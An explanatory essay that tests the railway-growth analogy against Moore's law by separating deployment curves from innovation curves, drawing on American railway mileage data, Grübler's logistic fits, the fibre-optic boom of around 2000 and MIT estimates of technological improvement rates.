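# Innovation curves and deployment curves: judging whether an exponential hardware trend will stop

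## The railway argument and the two kinds of curve

Computer hardware has improved roughly exponentially for more than half a century, and forecasters disagree about how long that can continue. One recurring argument that it will stop is that railway networks also grew fast for decades and then stopped growing. Whether this comparison is fair depends on the difference between deployment curves and innovation curves. A deployment curve shows how much of a technology is in place or in use, such as miles of track or the share of households with a telephone. An innovation curve shows how good the technology has become, or how fast new technical ideas arrive. Examples include the speed of the fastest train and the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) that a manufacturer can fit on a chip.

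Moore's law, the best-known hardware trend, is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a founder of the chip maker Intel, forecast a yearly doubling in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. Many people quote 18 months instead. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* gives that as the pace at which the doubling later settled, while others trace the figure to a claim about the speed of chips.

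Wil McCarthy (2002) applied the 18-month version to railways in *Runaway Train*, a satire for the January issue of *Wired*. The story starts from real events, such as the opening of the Stockton and Darlington line in 1825, then deliberately departs from them. American track grows from around 20 miles in 1831 to 1,024 in 1840 and 65,536 in 1849. By 1867, after engineers have bridged the Bering Strait, the connected network has 268,435,456 miles. It passes one light-year in 1888, reaches the nearest star six years later, and by the present day crosses the universe about a trillion times. The mileage figures are invented, including the modest-looking early ones. Most are powers of two, and those for 1840, 1849 and 1867 exactly match a doubling every 18 months.

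When the railway companies in the story run out of places to connect, they keep the doubling going by laying redundant track beside nearly every existing line, which lengthens the network without reaching anywhere new. When that no longer suffices, inventors come up with "vertical rail" in 1871 and a way into orbit the year after. McCarthy is making fun of people who extend a growth curve absurdly far and, it seems, of the faith that some invention will always keep the curve going. The remark near the end that "Our railroads get bigger, our computers get smaller" is more or less the standard objection to comparing railways with computers.

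### The argument in four premises

People also make the argument in earnest. One column from the 2000s gave computer chips about eleven more doublings at best, because a transistor cannot shrink below the size of an atom, and then pointed to the railways as an earlier case of the same S-shaped growth. Spelled out, the argument from railways has four premises, if one counts the conclusion as the last:

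1. Railway mileage grew exponentially for decades and then levelled off.
2. It levelled off because it was nearing a ceiling.
3. A hardware trend is growth of the same kind.
4. So the hardware trend will level off too.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which its defenders often base on a general rule about growth. For example, the blog post *Moore Mindset and the Logistic Planet* argues that on a finite planet, almost everything that looks exponential turns out to be logistic, or S-shaped with a flat top, like the growth of an animal population in a habitat with limited food. The post concedes that a computer chip is not a habitat, but predicts that the hardware trend will level off anyway. But premise 3 needs a reason to treat chips like habitats or railway networks.

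Premise 4 is weak in a different way, because almost nobody denies it as it stands. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil for seeing exponential trends everywhere, but credits him with knowing that "every exponential is just a sigmoid (or some other curve) in disguise". (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve.) The disagreement is over when the growth will level off. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the levelling-off argument from processing power to artificial intelligence. It acknowledges that a limit reached only after AI has used up the resources of the universe would come too late to matter to anyone. It therefore has to argue for a much nearer limit, at around the level of human knowledge, and it starts with the limits of Moore's law. Premise 4 is worth disputing only if it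 specifies when, or at what level, growth will stop.

### Stock, yearly addition and growth rate

The stock is the amount that exists at a given date, for instance the miles of track in use. The yearly addition is the change in the stock over a year, and the growth rate is the yearly addition divided by the stock at the start of that year. A network of 10,000 miles that gains 1,000 miles in a year has a growth rate of 10 per cent. If builders lay another 1,000 miles the next year, the growth rate drops to about 9 per cent. The growth rate can therefore fall while building stays steady, and a network can keep getting longer for decades after the yearly addition peaks. The same quantities can be defined for a technology's performance, with the level of performance in place of the stock and the yearly percentage improvement as the growth rate.

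Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays constant. With N for the stock at time t, N0 for its value at the start and r for the growth rate, the formula is

N = N0 exp(rt)

and the stock doubles every 0.693/r years, 0.693 being the natural logarithm of 2. A doubling time of 18 months gives an r of 0.46, which matches the "46 percent a year" in IEEE Spectrum. That figure is a continuous rate, like interest that a bank adds at every instant. From one December to the next the rise is 59 per cent. Two writers can easily quote different percentages for the same trend this way.

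The logistic curve has a ceiling, K:

N = K/(1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here t0 is the date at which the stock reaches half the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when the stock is still tiny. To find the growth rate at later dates, write u for exp(-r(t - t0)), so that N/K = 1/(1 + u). Differentiating N with respect to time gives a yearly addition of rKu/(1 + u)². Dividing by N leaves ru/(1 + u), and since u/(1 + u) is the same thing as 1 - N/K,

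growth rate = r(1 - N/K)

The growth rate starts at r and falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that the stock has reached. Suppose that r is 10 per cent and that a country has room for 100,000 miles of track:

| Track in place (miles) | Share of the ceiling | Growth rate | Yearly addition (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9% | 99 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.0% | 900 |
| 25,000 | 25% | 7.5% | 1,875 |
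| 50,000 | 50% | 5.0% | 2,500 |
| 90,000 | 90% | 1.0% | 900 |

At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen only from 10 per cent to 9, a change that an ordinary boom or slump in railway building could easily hide. The logistic and exponential paths are also hard to tell apart at this stage. Starting from 1,000 miles, the logistic network takes 24 years to reach 10,000 miles, by which time an exponential one would have 11,000. After another 22 years, the logistic network has 50,000 miles and the exponential one 99,000, so a forecaster who picked the wrong formula would be off by a factor of two.

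Early data are even less useful for estimating the ceiling, K. If the country had room for a million miles instead of 100,000, the growth rate at 10,000 miles would be 9.9 per cent instead of 9.0, and few historical series are clean enough to distinguish the two. Anyone estimating K at that stage has to use something other than the curve, such as demand, available land, money or physics. Premise 2 calls for similar caution after the fact, because a flattened curve does not show why growth stopped.

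The formula does suit the spread of a technology particularly well, because 1 - N/K is then the share of possible users or places that do not have the technology yet. Once half the towns worth connecting have a railway, only half are left to connect. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes a pattern across many products in which growth is slow at first, then fast, then reaches a natural plateau. Only radio declined noticeably on the way to its peak, during the Second World War. Energy planners accordingly treat the S-curve as a predictable path to "peak deployment", though what happens after the peak is less predictable.

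Performance can have a ceiling too, since nobody can make a working transistor smaller than an atom. But we have no reason to expect the improvement rate to decline smoothly as performance nears that ceiling. Improvement might continue at full speed until it reaches the limit, or it might slow long before then because the remaining ideas are too expensive to try. The logistic formula could still fit such a series by luck, but the same explanation would not apply.

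### The reply, and the terms it borrows

People reject the railway comparison because of this difference in mechanism. They argue that mileage counts copies of a known thing, while hardware performance reflects new ideas. The ten-thousandth mile of track requires land, iron and labour but hardly any invention, whereas somebody has to work out how to make a chip with twice as many transistors. On this view premise 3 is false, and the fate of the railways is no evidence either way about chips.

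The history of chipmaking gives the reply some support. *Moore's Law, past and future* points out that the familiar straight line of transistor counts "conceals a huge amount of innovation", because each step up depended on new materials and processes, and that it also conceals some significant discontinuities. A bolder version appeared in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), the same year as McCarthy's satire. The speaker expected the key features of a transistor to be a few atoms wide within about twelve years, and accepted that this would end Moore's law for that "paradigm", but denied that it would end the exponential growth of computing. In effect, the speaker claimed that a successor technology, a different one that takes over the same function, will arrive when the old one nears its limit. McCarthy's vertical rail is the comic version of this idea. The bolder version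 needs evidence of its own, because it forecasts that a successor will arrive on time, whereas the modest version says only that engineers needed new ideas for every past step.

The two kinds of curve reflect an older division that economists use for technical change. In its modern form, given in Stoneman's *Defining innovation*, invention is the generation of new ideas, innovation in the narrow sense is the translation of those ideas into new products and processes, and diffusion is the spread of those products and processes across their potential users. A deployment curve tracks diffusion, while an innovation curve mostly tracks invention and innovation together, because a train speed record, for example, needs both an idea and a working train.

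Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, finds that the credit economists usually give Joseph Schumpeter for the division is largely misplaced. Schumpeter sharply distinguished invention, an intellectual act "without importance to economic analysis", from innovation, a firm's decision to put an invention to use. But he wrote about imitation by rival entrepreneurs, used the word "diffusion" only once in this connection, and did not study how technologies spread through society. The sequence from invention to diffusion came from anthropologists, who disagreed about why distant societies have similar customs and tools. Some held that people everywhere invent the same things independently, others that inventions are rare and spread between societies. In 1923 Clark Wissler proposed a way to reconcile these views, in which invention comes first and diffusion follows.

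Economists were using similar sequences by around 1950. W. Rupert Maclaurin's is probably the most useful here, because in 1953 he proposed measuring each stage with different statistics. According to Godin, Maclaurin proposed patents and numbers of research workers for invention; sales, productivity and investment figures for innovation; and growth curves of products and services for diffusion, broken down by region and by the time they took to win mass acceptance. Miles of track would have been a diffusion statistic in this scheme. So the idea that one should not judge the pace of invention by a diffusion statistic is at least seventy years old.

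Schumpeter uses "innovation" for any new combination in production, which is broader than the definition above. The difference matters for railways because he treated them as a central case. His *Business Cycles* (1939) has a section titled "Railroadization", and Andersen (2002), in *Railroadization as Schumpeter's Standard Case*, notes that Schumpeter declared the railroad the standard example of the book's analysis. *Railroads as an Economic Force in American Development*, an article that applies the theory to American lines, includes new resources and new areas in its list of what an innovation may centre on. A company that lays ordinary track into a territory without railways may therefore be innovating in Schumpeter's sense, though under the definitions above it is only deploying. A reader who finds "railway innovation" in work of this school needs to know which sense the author means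 before comparing it with a chart of transistor counts.

### A question for sorting a series

Most series can be sorted by asking whether building another identical unit would raise the number. If it would not, the number can rise only when somebody makes a better unit, and the series is an innovation curve. If it would, the series contains deployment, and we still need to check whether it contains anything else.

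| Series | Would another identical unit raise it? | Kind of curve |
|---|---|---|
| Miles of track | Yes: another mile of the same track adds a mile | Deployment |
| Speed of the fastest train | No: a second identical train is no faster | Innovation |
| Transistors per chip | No: a second identical chip has the same number | Innovation |
| Calculations per second per dollar | No: a second identical computer doubles the calculations and also the cost | Innovation |
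| Total installed computing power | Yes, but replacing old machines with faster ones raises it too | Mixed |

The kind of curve depends on exactly what the series measures. The speed of the fastest train is a performance frontier, the best that any example of the technology has achieved up to a given date, so building another copy of an existing train cannot change it. But a railway company can raise the average speed of all trains by buying more of its existing express trains, with no engineering progress, so that average is a mixed curve.

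Total installed computing power is mixed for a simpler reason. An operator can double it with twice as many of the same chips, or with the same number of chips that are each twice as fast, and you can't tell from the total alone which happened. Adding the single extra computer in the table does not raise calculations per dollar, but this assumes the price stays fixed. If factories learn to make a computer more cheaply by making many of them, a long production run of identical machines will raise calculations per dollar. The question sorts series by what goes into the number, but it doesn't identify what causes the number to change.

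Aaronson's list of Kurzweil's exponentials includes both kinds of curve. Building one more identical chip, scanner or sequencing machine would not change transistor density, the resolution of brain imaging or the cost of DNA sequencing. One more phone or Internet host (a computer connected to the network) would add to the number of phones or hosts, and both numbers have an obvious ceiling, as railways did, because people want only so many phones. Economic output is mixed. All of these can look like the same straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the railway comparison fits phones and hosts much better than it fits the first three.

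### Three difficulties for the reply

The reply removes a reason for believing premise 4 but does not show that the premise is false, because innovation curves can stop too. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, Kressel argues that the ability to shrink transistors is reaching physical limits, but that fears of stagnating computing power are premature because computer systems still improve in other ways. Both claims could be true. A forecast that transistor shrinking will end can rest on physical grounds, without the railway comparison. Someone who forecasts that computing will keep improving has to name the performance measure they expect to keep rising, and defend that forecast without relying on the difference between mileage and ideas.

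Many of the series that people quote as hardware trends also mix innovation with deployment. If a company reports that the total computing power of its data centres has grown tenfold, part of the rise comes from better chips and part from buying more of them. More chips need money, buildings and electricity, much as more track needed money and land. The railway comparison is reasonable for that part of the growth, and the reply does not cover it. The reply is stronger when better chips account for more of the growth.

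The most serious difficulty for the reply is that innovation may depend on deployment. The reply works best if the two are independent, so that engineers would keep finding improvements at the same pace after everyone who wanted a chip had one. But sales fund research, and manufacturers learn by manufacturing. According to the learning curve, or Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If something like that drives progress in hardware, a levelling-off in deployment would slow improvement as well. The railway argument would then have a stronger version, with premise 3 replaced by a claim about how innovation is funded and how manufacturers learn.

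Anthropologists met a version of this problem in the 1920s. Bronisław Malinowski held that invention and diffusion were "always mixed, always inseparable", as Godin quotes him, because people who adopt a thing from elsewhere alter it as they do so. His view concerned customs and tools, and does not by itself show that the same is true of semiconductors. Diffusion can also slow invention. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Moore’s law =>Exponential progress*, contrasts computing, which developed amid rapid change, with telecommunications, where being an infrastructure business "has limited the overall pace of change". The slide offers little evidence beyond the example of high-definition television, but the mechanism is plausible, because a company with a large, working cable network has reason to delay replacing it.

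## What network mileage measures and why it levels off

The first two premises of the railway argument are that mileage grew exponentially for decades and that it levelled off near a ceiling. American records are detailed enough to test both. *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*, a series from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the miles added each year from 1831 to 1911. The lengths below are running totals of these additions, starting from the 23 miles that Thompson gives for 1830 in *Elementary Economics*. The 1916 figure comes from RailServe.com's *U.S. Railroad Route Miles and Revenue*, and the last two columns are calculated from the data.

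| Year | Length (miles) | Growth factor since the previous row | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 23 | | |
| 1840 | 2,818 | 123 | 62% |
| 1850 | 9,021 | 3.2 | 12% |
| 1860 | 30,626 | 3.4 | 13% |
| 1870 | 52,722 | 1.7 | 5.6% |
| 1880 | 93,062 | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 1890 | 166,503 | 1.8 | 6.0% |
| 1900 | 194,062 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 1910 | 239,984 | 1.2 | 2.1% |
| 1916 | 254,037 | 1.06 (six years) | 1.0% |

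The factor for the 1830s means little because it depends on the mileage assumed for 1830. Using the Census Office's count of 39.80 miles lowers it from 123 to 71. The factors for later decades are more reliable, though other counts give somewhat different results. The mileages in Kennedy's *Progress of Railroads in the United States for the Decade 1850-1860* imply a factor of 3.6 for the 1850s. Cain's *Road mileage operated by railroads* includes only companies that reported their earnings, and its figures imply a factor of 1.9 for the 1880s.

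American railway mileage grew roughly exponentially for about two decades, the 1840s and 1850s. At the pace of the 1850s, the network would have passed its eventual maximum in about 1877, when its actual length was 79,000 miles. It grew at close to 6 per cent a year from 1860 to 1890, which could count as a second, slower exponential, and at around 2 per cent after that. Premise 1 is roughly true, but exponential growth ended in 1860, or in 1890 if the slower period counts, at least 26 years before the network's length peaked in 1916.

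People at the time would have had trouble noticing that growth was no longer exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, judges that an exponential and an S-curve become clearly different once the gap between them reaches 15 per cent, which happens at about 13 per cent of the ceiling. The American network passed 13 per cent of its 1916 length in 1863, during the Civil War. Companies were then building about 800 miles a year, down from an average of more than 2,000 in the 1850s, and the war was the obvious explanation for the slowdown. In 1871 they built 7,379 miles, twice as many as in the best year before the war.

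### Grübler's fitted curves

Grübler (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, fitted S-curves to the lengths of canal and railway networks in several countries. Each logistic curve has three numbers to estimate: the ceiling (K), the midpoint (t0) and the growth time, which is the number of years it takes to get from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling. The growth time equals 4.39/r, where r is the early growth rate in the logistic formula and 4.39 is the natural logarithm of 81. Rearranging that formula gives

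ln(N/(K - N)) = r(t - t0)

so a logistic series, plotted this way with the right ceiling K, becomes a straight line. The fitting program looks for the values that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible, using either the original lengths or the straightened version. Grübler tried several formulas and fitting methods, and published the results that fitted best.

| Network | Fitted ceiling (km) | Midpoint | Growth time (years) | Greatest length, as a share of the fitted ceiling |
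|---|---|---|---|---|
| English canals | 5,880 | 1784 | 84 | 96%, around 1850 |
| French canals | 4,825 | 1832 | 41 | 99%, 1867 |
| American canals | 7,010 | 1835 | 31 | 98%, 1861 |
| German railways | 66,800 | 1882 | 57 | 95%, 1913 |
| French railways | 42,500 | 1876 | 47 | 100%, 1933 |
| American railways | 526,100 | 1891 | 55 | 92%, 1929 |
| World railways | 1,323,000 | 1893 | 57 | 95%, 1930 |

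The American railway figures are for main track, a wider count than the route miles above, so they peak later and higher, at about 300,000 miles in 1929. Route mileage grew with similar timing, passing 10 per cent of its 1916 length in 1858, half in 1885 and 90 per cent in 1908, a growth time of 50 years.

Countries that started late tended to build faster, so their networks stopped growing at about the same time as the early starters'. The three canal systems all reached their greatest length between about 1850 and 1867, although the English one started several decades earlier.

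### How much a good fit proves

Nearly all these curves have a very high R², the usual measure of fit, which is 1 when a curve accounts for all the variation in the data. But network length rises almost every year, so nearly any smooth rising curve would have a high R². Modis similarly points out that a steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, even though one describes the other very poorly. He is criticizing Kurzweil's exponential fits, but the same caution applies to S-curve fits.

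Grübler's own tests show how little R² says about the ceiling. He fitted nine versions of the S-curve to American data for 1855 to 1920, some symmetrical and some lopsided, and all nine had an R² above 0.99. Their ceilings ranged from 333,000 miles to 549,000, and the network stopped at 300,000. For British railways between 1855 and 1912, the version with the highest R² had the worst ceiling, 27 per cent too high. (R² isn't strictly comparable between these versions, as Grübler warns, because some of them measure errors on transformed data.)

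A curve can also match the network's length over time while getting the growth rates wrong. A growth time of 54.5 years, the unrounded American figure, implies an early growth rate of about 8 per cent a year, but route mileage grew at 12 or 13 per cent a year in the 1840s and 1850s. The fitted curve shows the network growing by about 40 per cent over the 1890s, but route mileage grew by only 17 per cent. The comparison is rough because the curve and the route mileage figures measure different things, but the gaps are large. They matter because the logistic formula is supposed to explain a steady decline in the growth rate.

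The fits provide a consistent way to compare the timing of growth between countries, but Grübler treats the formulas as descriptive tools that give no insight into causes on their own. The accuracy of the description also depends on the records. Britain's early railway growth looks unusually fast partly because the official statistics left out the private horse-drawn lines that already served the mines.

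### Imitation and replacement

A logistic fit would be better evidence for premise 2 if there were an independent reason to expect logistic growth. The usual reason is the epidemic model of adoption, in which a new technology spreads like an infection. Suppose that K people could adopt it and N already have. Each adopter would persuade b others a year if everybody they met were still a non-adopter, but only a share 1 - N/K of them are, so

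new adopters per year = bN(1 - N/K)

This is the logistic equation, with b in place of r. Grübler traces the idea to the sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who in 1895 described social change as a kind of sleepwalking imitation. He finds support for it in later research on how people learn about innovations. The economist Edwin Mansfield developed an influential economic version in 1961, part of a line of work that tied the speed of adoption to how profitable the innovation was.

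The epidemic model suits farmers or firms who copy their neighbours. It suits miles of track much less well, because a railway company decides to build by comparing costs with expected traffic, not by copying existing track. Imitation plausibly did matter in the decision to have railways at all. Grübler reproduces a curve of the dates when 40 countries began building. Its growth time is 56 years, almost the same as the 57 for world mileage, but the curve is about 40 years earlier. It looks as if countries copied one another and then took decades to build. The model also takes K as given, so it cannot explain why a network stops growing at a particular length.

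J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry applied the same mathematics in 1971 to the replacement of an old technology by a new one. With F for the new technology's share of the market, their model is

F/(1 - F) = exp(a + bt)

where b sets the speed and a the date. They assumed that the two technologies compete, that the new one will take the whole market once it has a few per cent of it, and that its share grows at a rate proportional to the share still held by the old one. Their 17 examples included synthetic fibres and a new process for making steel. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the model has no unknown ceiling to estimate, which is a considerable advantage over fitting lengths.

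For example, London once got almost all of its coal by ship. Railways brought in 0.2 per cent of it in 1845 and, according to Grübler, more than 65 per cent within 30 years. If the share was 65 per cent in 1875, F/(1 - F) rose from 0.002 to 1.86, a factor of about 930. The natural logarithm of 930 is 6.8, and dividing that by 30 years gives b = 0.23. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.39/0.23, or about 19 years. The model covers only shares, though, and in a growing market the old technology can lose share for years while carrying more traffic than ever.

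### Why the building stopped

Grübler's railway densities for the mid-1920s count against the idea that countries ran out of room, which is the explanation closest to the finite-planet version of the railway argument. Britain had 16 kilometres of railway per 100 square kilometres of land, and the United States had 4.3. Per 10,000 inhabitants, the United States had 38 kilometres and Britain about 9. If land had set the limit, the United States could have built almost four times as much railway as it did, and if population had set it, Britain could have built more than four times as much. Large parts of the United States are desert and mountain, which weakens the land comparison. Still, Grübler concludes that resource scarcity as such did not directly constrain any of the transport networks he studied.

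A more likely cause is that builders take the best routes first. The canal that started the English boom, opened in 1761, ran from the Duke of Bridgewater's coal mine to Manchester, where the coal had a ready market. Later lines have to connect smaller places or duplicate existing routes, and eventually the next line will not earn back its cost. Some countries built past that point. Grübler mentions Austrian lines on which carrying a passenger one kilometre cost the state railway more than a Viennese taxi fare. By the end of the nineteenth century, French railways also could no longer grow much by taking business from other carriers, because they already had close to 90 per cent of passenger traffic and about 70 per cent of freight.

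The effect of capital shortages is clear in NBER's yearly figures. American building fell by 77 per cent between 1871 and 1875, a period that included the financial panic of 1873. It recovered to a record 12,876 miles in 1887, then fell by 87 per cent by 1896, after another panic. In the second recovery, it never exceeded 5,500 miles a year. Lack of capital probably explains the depth of the troughs, but if it had been the only problem, building would likely have returned to its old level when credit recovered.

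The remaining possible cause is the successor technology, which for railways means cars, lorries and later aircraft. Cain, in *Transportation*, gives 8,000 registered motor vehicles in the United States in 1900 and 458,000 ten years later. Railway growth had already dropped to 1.5 per cent a year in the 1890s, when there were hardly any cars, so cars cannot have caused the slowdown, though they may well have prevented a revival. English canals also slowed before their successor arrived. Grübler's curve for them was already flattening by 1800, a generation before the first public steam railway, and the railways seem to have had no effect on the building that remained. The railways later took over or closed many of the canals, and no second wave of canal building followed. The American canal network shrank from about 7,000 kilometres to less than 2,900 by the end of the nineteenth century.

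Some evidence supports giving the successor a larger role. Railway networks in the industrial countries stopped growing at roughly the same time, mostly around 1930, although they had started decades apart and reached very different densities. Grübler suggests that the window for building railways closed as a new set of technologies based on the car took over. The Soviet Union, which in his view largely stayed out of that change, doubled its network from about 71,000 kilometres in 1918 to 145,600 in 1986. Neither fact is conclusive, because the Depression may also have contributed to the common date, and Soviet planners did not need new lines to be profitable.

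A ceiling can also move. According to Cain, canals and railways eclipsed American highways after about 1830, and the car later restored them to prominence. Grübler points out that before the car, even ambitious road-building programmes could do little to speed up a horse-drawn wagon. The car made it worth building far more road, so an analyst who took the stagnation of the roads in the 1850s as their final ceiling would have been badly wrong.

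Premise 2 therefore holds only if "ceiling" means the length beyond which another line was not worth building. For railways, that length depended on traffic, capital, government policy and the available alternatives, all of which changed as the network grew.

### A shorter network that carries more

Even the date of the peak depends on whether one counts route miles or track miles. Route miles measure the network's reach and count a stretch of line once, however many tracks run side by side, while track miles count every track. According to *U.S. Railroad Route Miles and Revenue*, American route miles fell by 2,861 between 1916 and 1921, while track miles rose by 10,517.

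Traffic diverged even further from route length. NBER's *Railroad Revenue Freight Ton-Miles for United States* measures freight in ton-miles, where one ton-mile is a ton carried for a mile. In the 1890s, freight rose 86 per cent, from 76.2 billion ton-miles to 141.6 billion, while the network grew by only 17 per cent. Freight kept rising after route length had peaked. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* reports that traffic in 1925 exceeded that of 1923, the previous peak year. The encyclopedia entry *Rail transportation in the United States* gives 1.71 trillion ton-miles for 2014, on a system of about 137,000 miles. The system was then a little over half as long as in 1916, but it carried about twelve times as much freight as in 1900, or roughly 17 times as much per mile.

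Grübler writes that American railways entirely lost the long-distance passenger market to cars and aircraft. The decline in network length thus coincided with both enormous growth in freight and the collapse of long-distance passenger traffic. Ton-miles come much closer to measuring use, although they also rise when the same goods travel further. Part of the gain in traffic per mile of track came from better trains, which may even have kept mileage down, because a line that can carry more traffic postpones the need for a second one.

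### Optical fibre around 2000

Optical fibre, the glass strands that carry data as pulses of light, is a harder case because the size of the network can be measured in several ways. Route length is the distance along which a company has laid cable. Dunay (2000) reports in *Identity Crisis* that American long-distance carriers added 50,000 route-kilometres in 1998 and 80,000 in 1999, and expected them to add 95,000 in 2000. Fibre length counts every strand in the cable. Channel Futures' *Fiber Buildout Boom Continues* describes an expansion that would give Metromedia more than 380,000 miles of fibre on 1,000 route miles, or around 380 strands along the route.

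A strand carries nothing until somebody "lights" it by attaching lasers and receivers. By the late 1990s engineers could also send several wavelengths of light through one strand at once, each carrying its own data. The working capacity of a route is then

lit strands × lit wavelengths per strand × bits per second per wavelength

If a company lights 10 of the 100 strands in a cable and sends 8 wavelengths through each strand, at 10 gigabits per second per wavelength, the cable's capacity is 800 gigabits per second. Lighting the other 90 strands would raise that tenfold, and going from 8 wavelengths to 80 would raise it another tenfold, without any new trench. Route length and the number of lit strands are deployment series. The most data anyone can send through one strand is an innovation series, and a network's total capacity is a mix of the two.

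These quantities changed in very different ways. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) recall in *Growth of the Internet* that around 1990 carriers and most of their suppliers saw no need for multiple wavelengths, and that around 1995 the common view was that eight would be enough for the foreseeable future. By 2001 people worried that there was too much capacity. Much of the installed fibre was unlit, and companies often used only a few wavelengths on the strands they had lit. Route length therefore overstated the capacity in use, and it greatly understated what the same cables could carry with more equipment at their ends.

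Builders also had the wrong figure for demand, usually that Internet traffic doubled every three or four months. *Internet growth*, by Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, lists serious people who repeated this claim, including Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In a later message to a network engineers' mailing list, *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, Odlyzko links the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days to the telecoms company WorldCom and its Internet subsidiary UUNet.

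The claim had once been true. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic on American backbones (the main long-distance links) rose from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 two years later, doubling about every 3.7 months. Traffic then went back to doubling about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s, and reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month by December 2000. If it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996, it would have reached over 37 million, at least a thousand times their estimate. Coffman and Odlyzko did a similar calculation from 1994, assuming a doubling every three months, and found that every American user would have had to receive about 5 megabits per second around the clock.

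Some builders also believed that traffic would fill whatever capacity they installed. JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to North America in May 1998 and announced that usage had quickly climbed above 80 of the 90 megabits per second available. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had grown by less than a third. Weekday utilization fell from nearly 60 per cent before the upgrade to between 31 and 37 per cent after it.

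Better figures were available well before telecoms shares collapsed in 2000. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put the growth of traffic at about 100 per cent a year. Some analysts blamed the collapse on a sudden slowdown in traffic, but Coffman and Odlyzko found none. In their account, investors had realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. Traffic on the network of Telstra, the largest Australian carrier, almost exactly doubled every year from November 1997 to November 2000. Someone who looked only at the building boom and the crash could easily have concluded that the Internet was reaching its ceiling, even though its traffic was still doubling every year.

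## What performance curves measure, and whether they slow when adoption does

Mileage, fibre length and traffic measure how much of a technology people have built or how heavily they use it. Finding out whether the technology keeps improving after construction slows requires a performance curve, which tracks how well the best examples do their job.

Much of the work on these curves comes from Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues. They define a technological domain as a function, such as storing data, combined with a body of knowledge for performing it, such as optical discs. They then choose a measure for each domain, usually output per unit of cost, weight or volume. Examples are watts per dollar for piston engines, watts per kilogram for electric motors and megabits per cubic centimetre for optical discs. Building a second identical motor would not raise the watts per kilogram, so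 these are innovation curves.

Next they discard everything except the records. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, define the long-term trend by the products that beat all earlier ones in the whole domain, not just in one company's range. Finally they fit an exponential to these points:

P(t) = P0 exp(kt)

This is the formula for exponential growth again, with performance in place of the stock. The improvement rate, k, is the slope of the line on a logarithmic scale.

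Suppose that the best engine on the market gave 10 watts per dollar in 1900, 14 in 1905 and 20 in 1910, and that a new model in 1908 gave only 12. We exclude the 1908 model because the 1905 engine was better. The natural logarithms of the other three figures are 2.30, 2.64 and 3.00, and the best-fitting line through them rises by 0.069 a year. So k is 6.9 per cent a year, and performance doubles every ten years.

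Keeping only the records makes sense for measuring what engineers can do, but it makes stagnation hard to see. If nobody beats the 1910 engine until 1930, the series has no points in between, and the fitted line runs straight across the gap. If nobody ever beats it, the series ends in 1910, and the fit stays excellent because the later years add no points.

### How fast different technologies improve

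*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) covers performance trends in 28 domains, using 71 measures. The improvement rates ranged from 3.1 to 65 per cent a year, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018). If these are values of k, the slowest domain takes 22 years to double its performance and the fastest takes about 13 months.

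*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) offers an explanation for both the exponential shape and the wide range. In the paper's model, inventors get new ideas by combining existing ones, often by analogy. The Wright brothers, for instance, saw that a pilot has to control an aircraft actively, as a cyclist controls a bicycle, and birds gave them the idea of moving the wing tips. More ideas allow more combinations, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially.

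Designers in each domain can use only the ideas that fit their products. When the parts of a product interact strongly, changing one part causes problems in others, so fewer ideas fit. Machines that carry power tend to have this problem more than chips, which handle information. The rate of improvement also depends on how strongly performance responds to a design change, such as a change in size.

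If the model is right, a domain's improvement rate depends mostly on the physical characteristics of its products and shouldn't depend much on whether most people already own one. But the model also depends on a continuing supply of basic new ideas from science, so it does not imply that exponential improvement will last forever.

Singh and his co-authors wanted improvement rates for the technologies that nobody had measured. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) had found a correlation of 0.76 between a domain's measured improvement rate and a patent measure, roughly how much and how soon later patents cite the domain's patents. Singh and his colleagues sorted 97 per cent of American patents into 1,757 domains and estimated each domain's rate from a related measure, how central its patents are in the citation network. Their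 estimates run from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 per cent for a type of network-management software.

MIT News rightly calls these figures predictions. The highest predicted rate is 3.5 times the highest rate in the 28-domain collection, and the fastest domains are mostly software, for which hardly anyone has kept long performance records. The method gives each domain a single rate, so it cannot show whether improvement slows as a product spreads.

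### Which technologies have long records

The measured domains number about 30 and cover less than 15 per cent of American patents. A domain is included only if people made comparable measurements of it over a long period. People are less likely to keep measuring a technology that has stopped improving, so the technologies with long, clean records are disproportionately those that kept improving. The finding that nearly all of these domains improve exponentially would be more convincing if researchers had chosen them before knowing how they turned out.

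Singh and colleagues defend the exponential against people who see S-curves in performance data, arguing that the flattening in well-known examples affected only one company's components or didn't last, and that a short stretch of a noisy exponential can easily look like an S. This is a fair point about forecasting from short series, but their definition also helps their case. A record curve switches to the next product generation as soon as that generation performs better, so the old one can flatten without affecting the curve. The impression also depends on which series are selected. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists 18 plateaus in eleven performance series, though its title suggests that its compilers were looking for plateaus.

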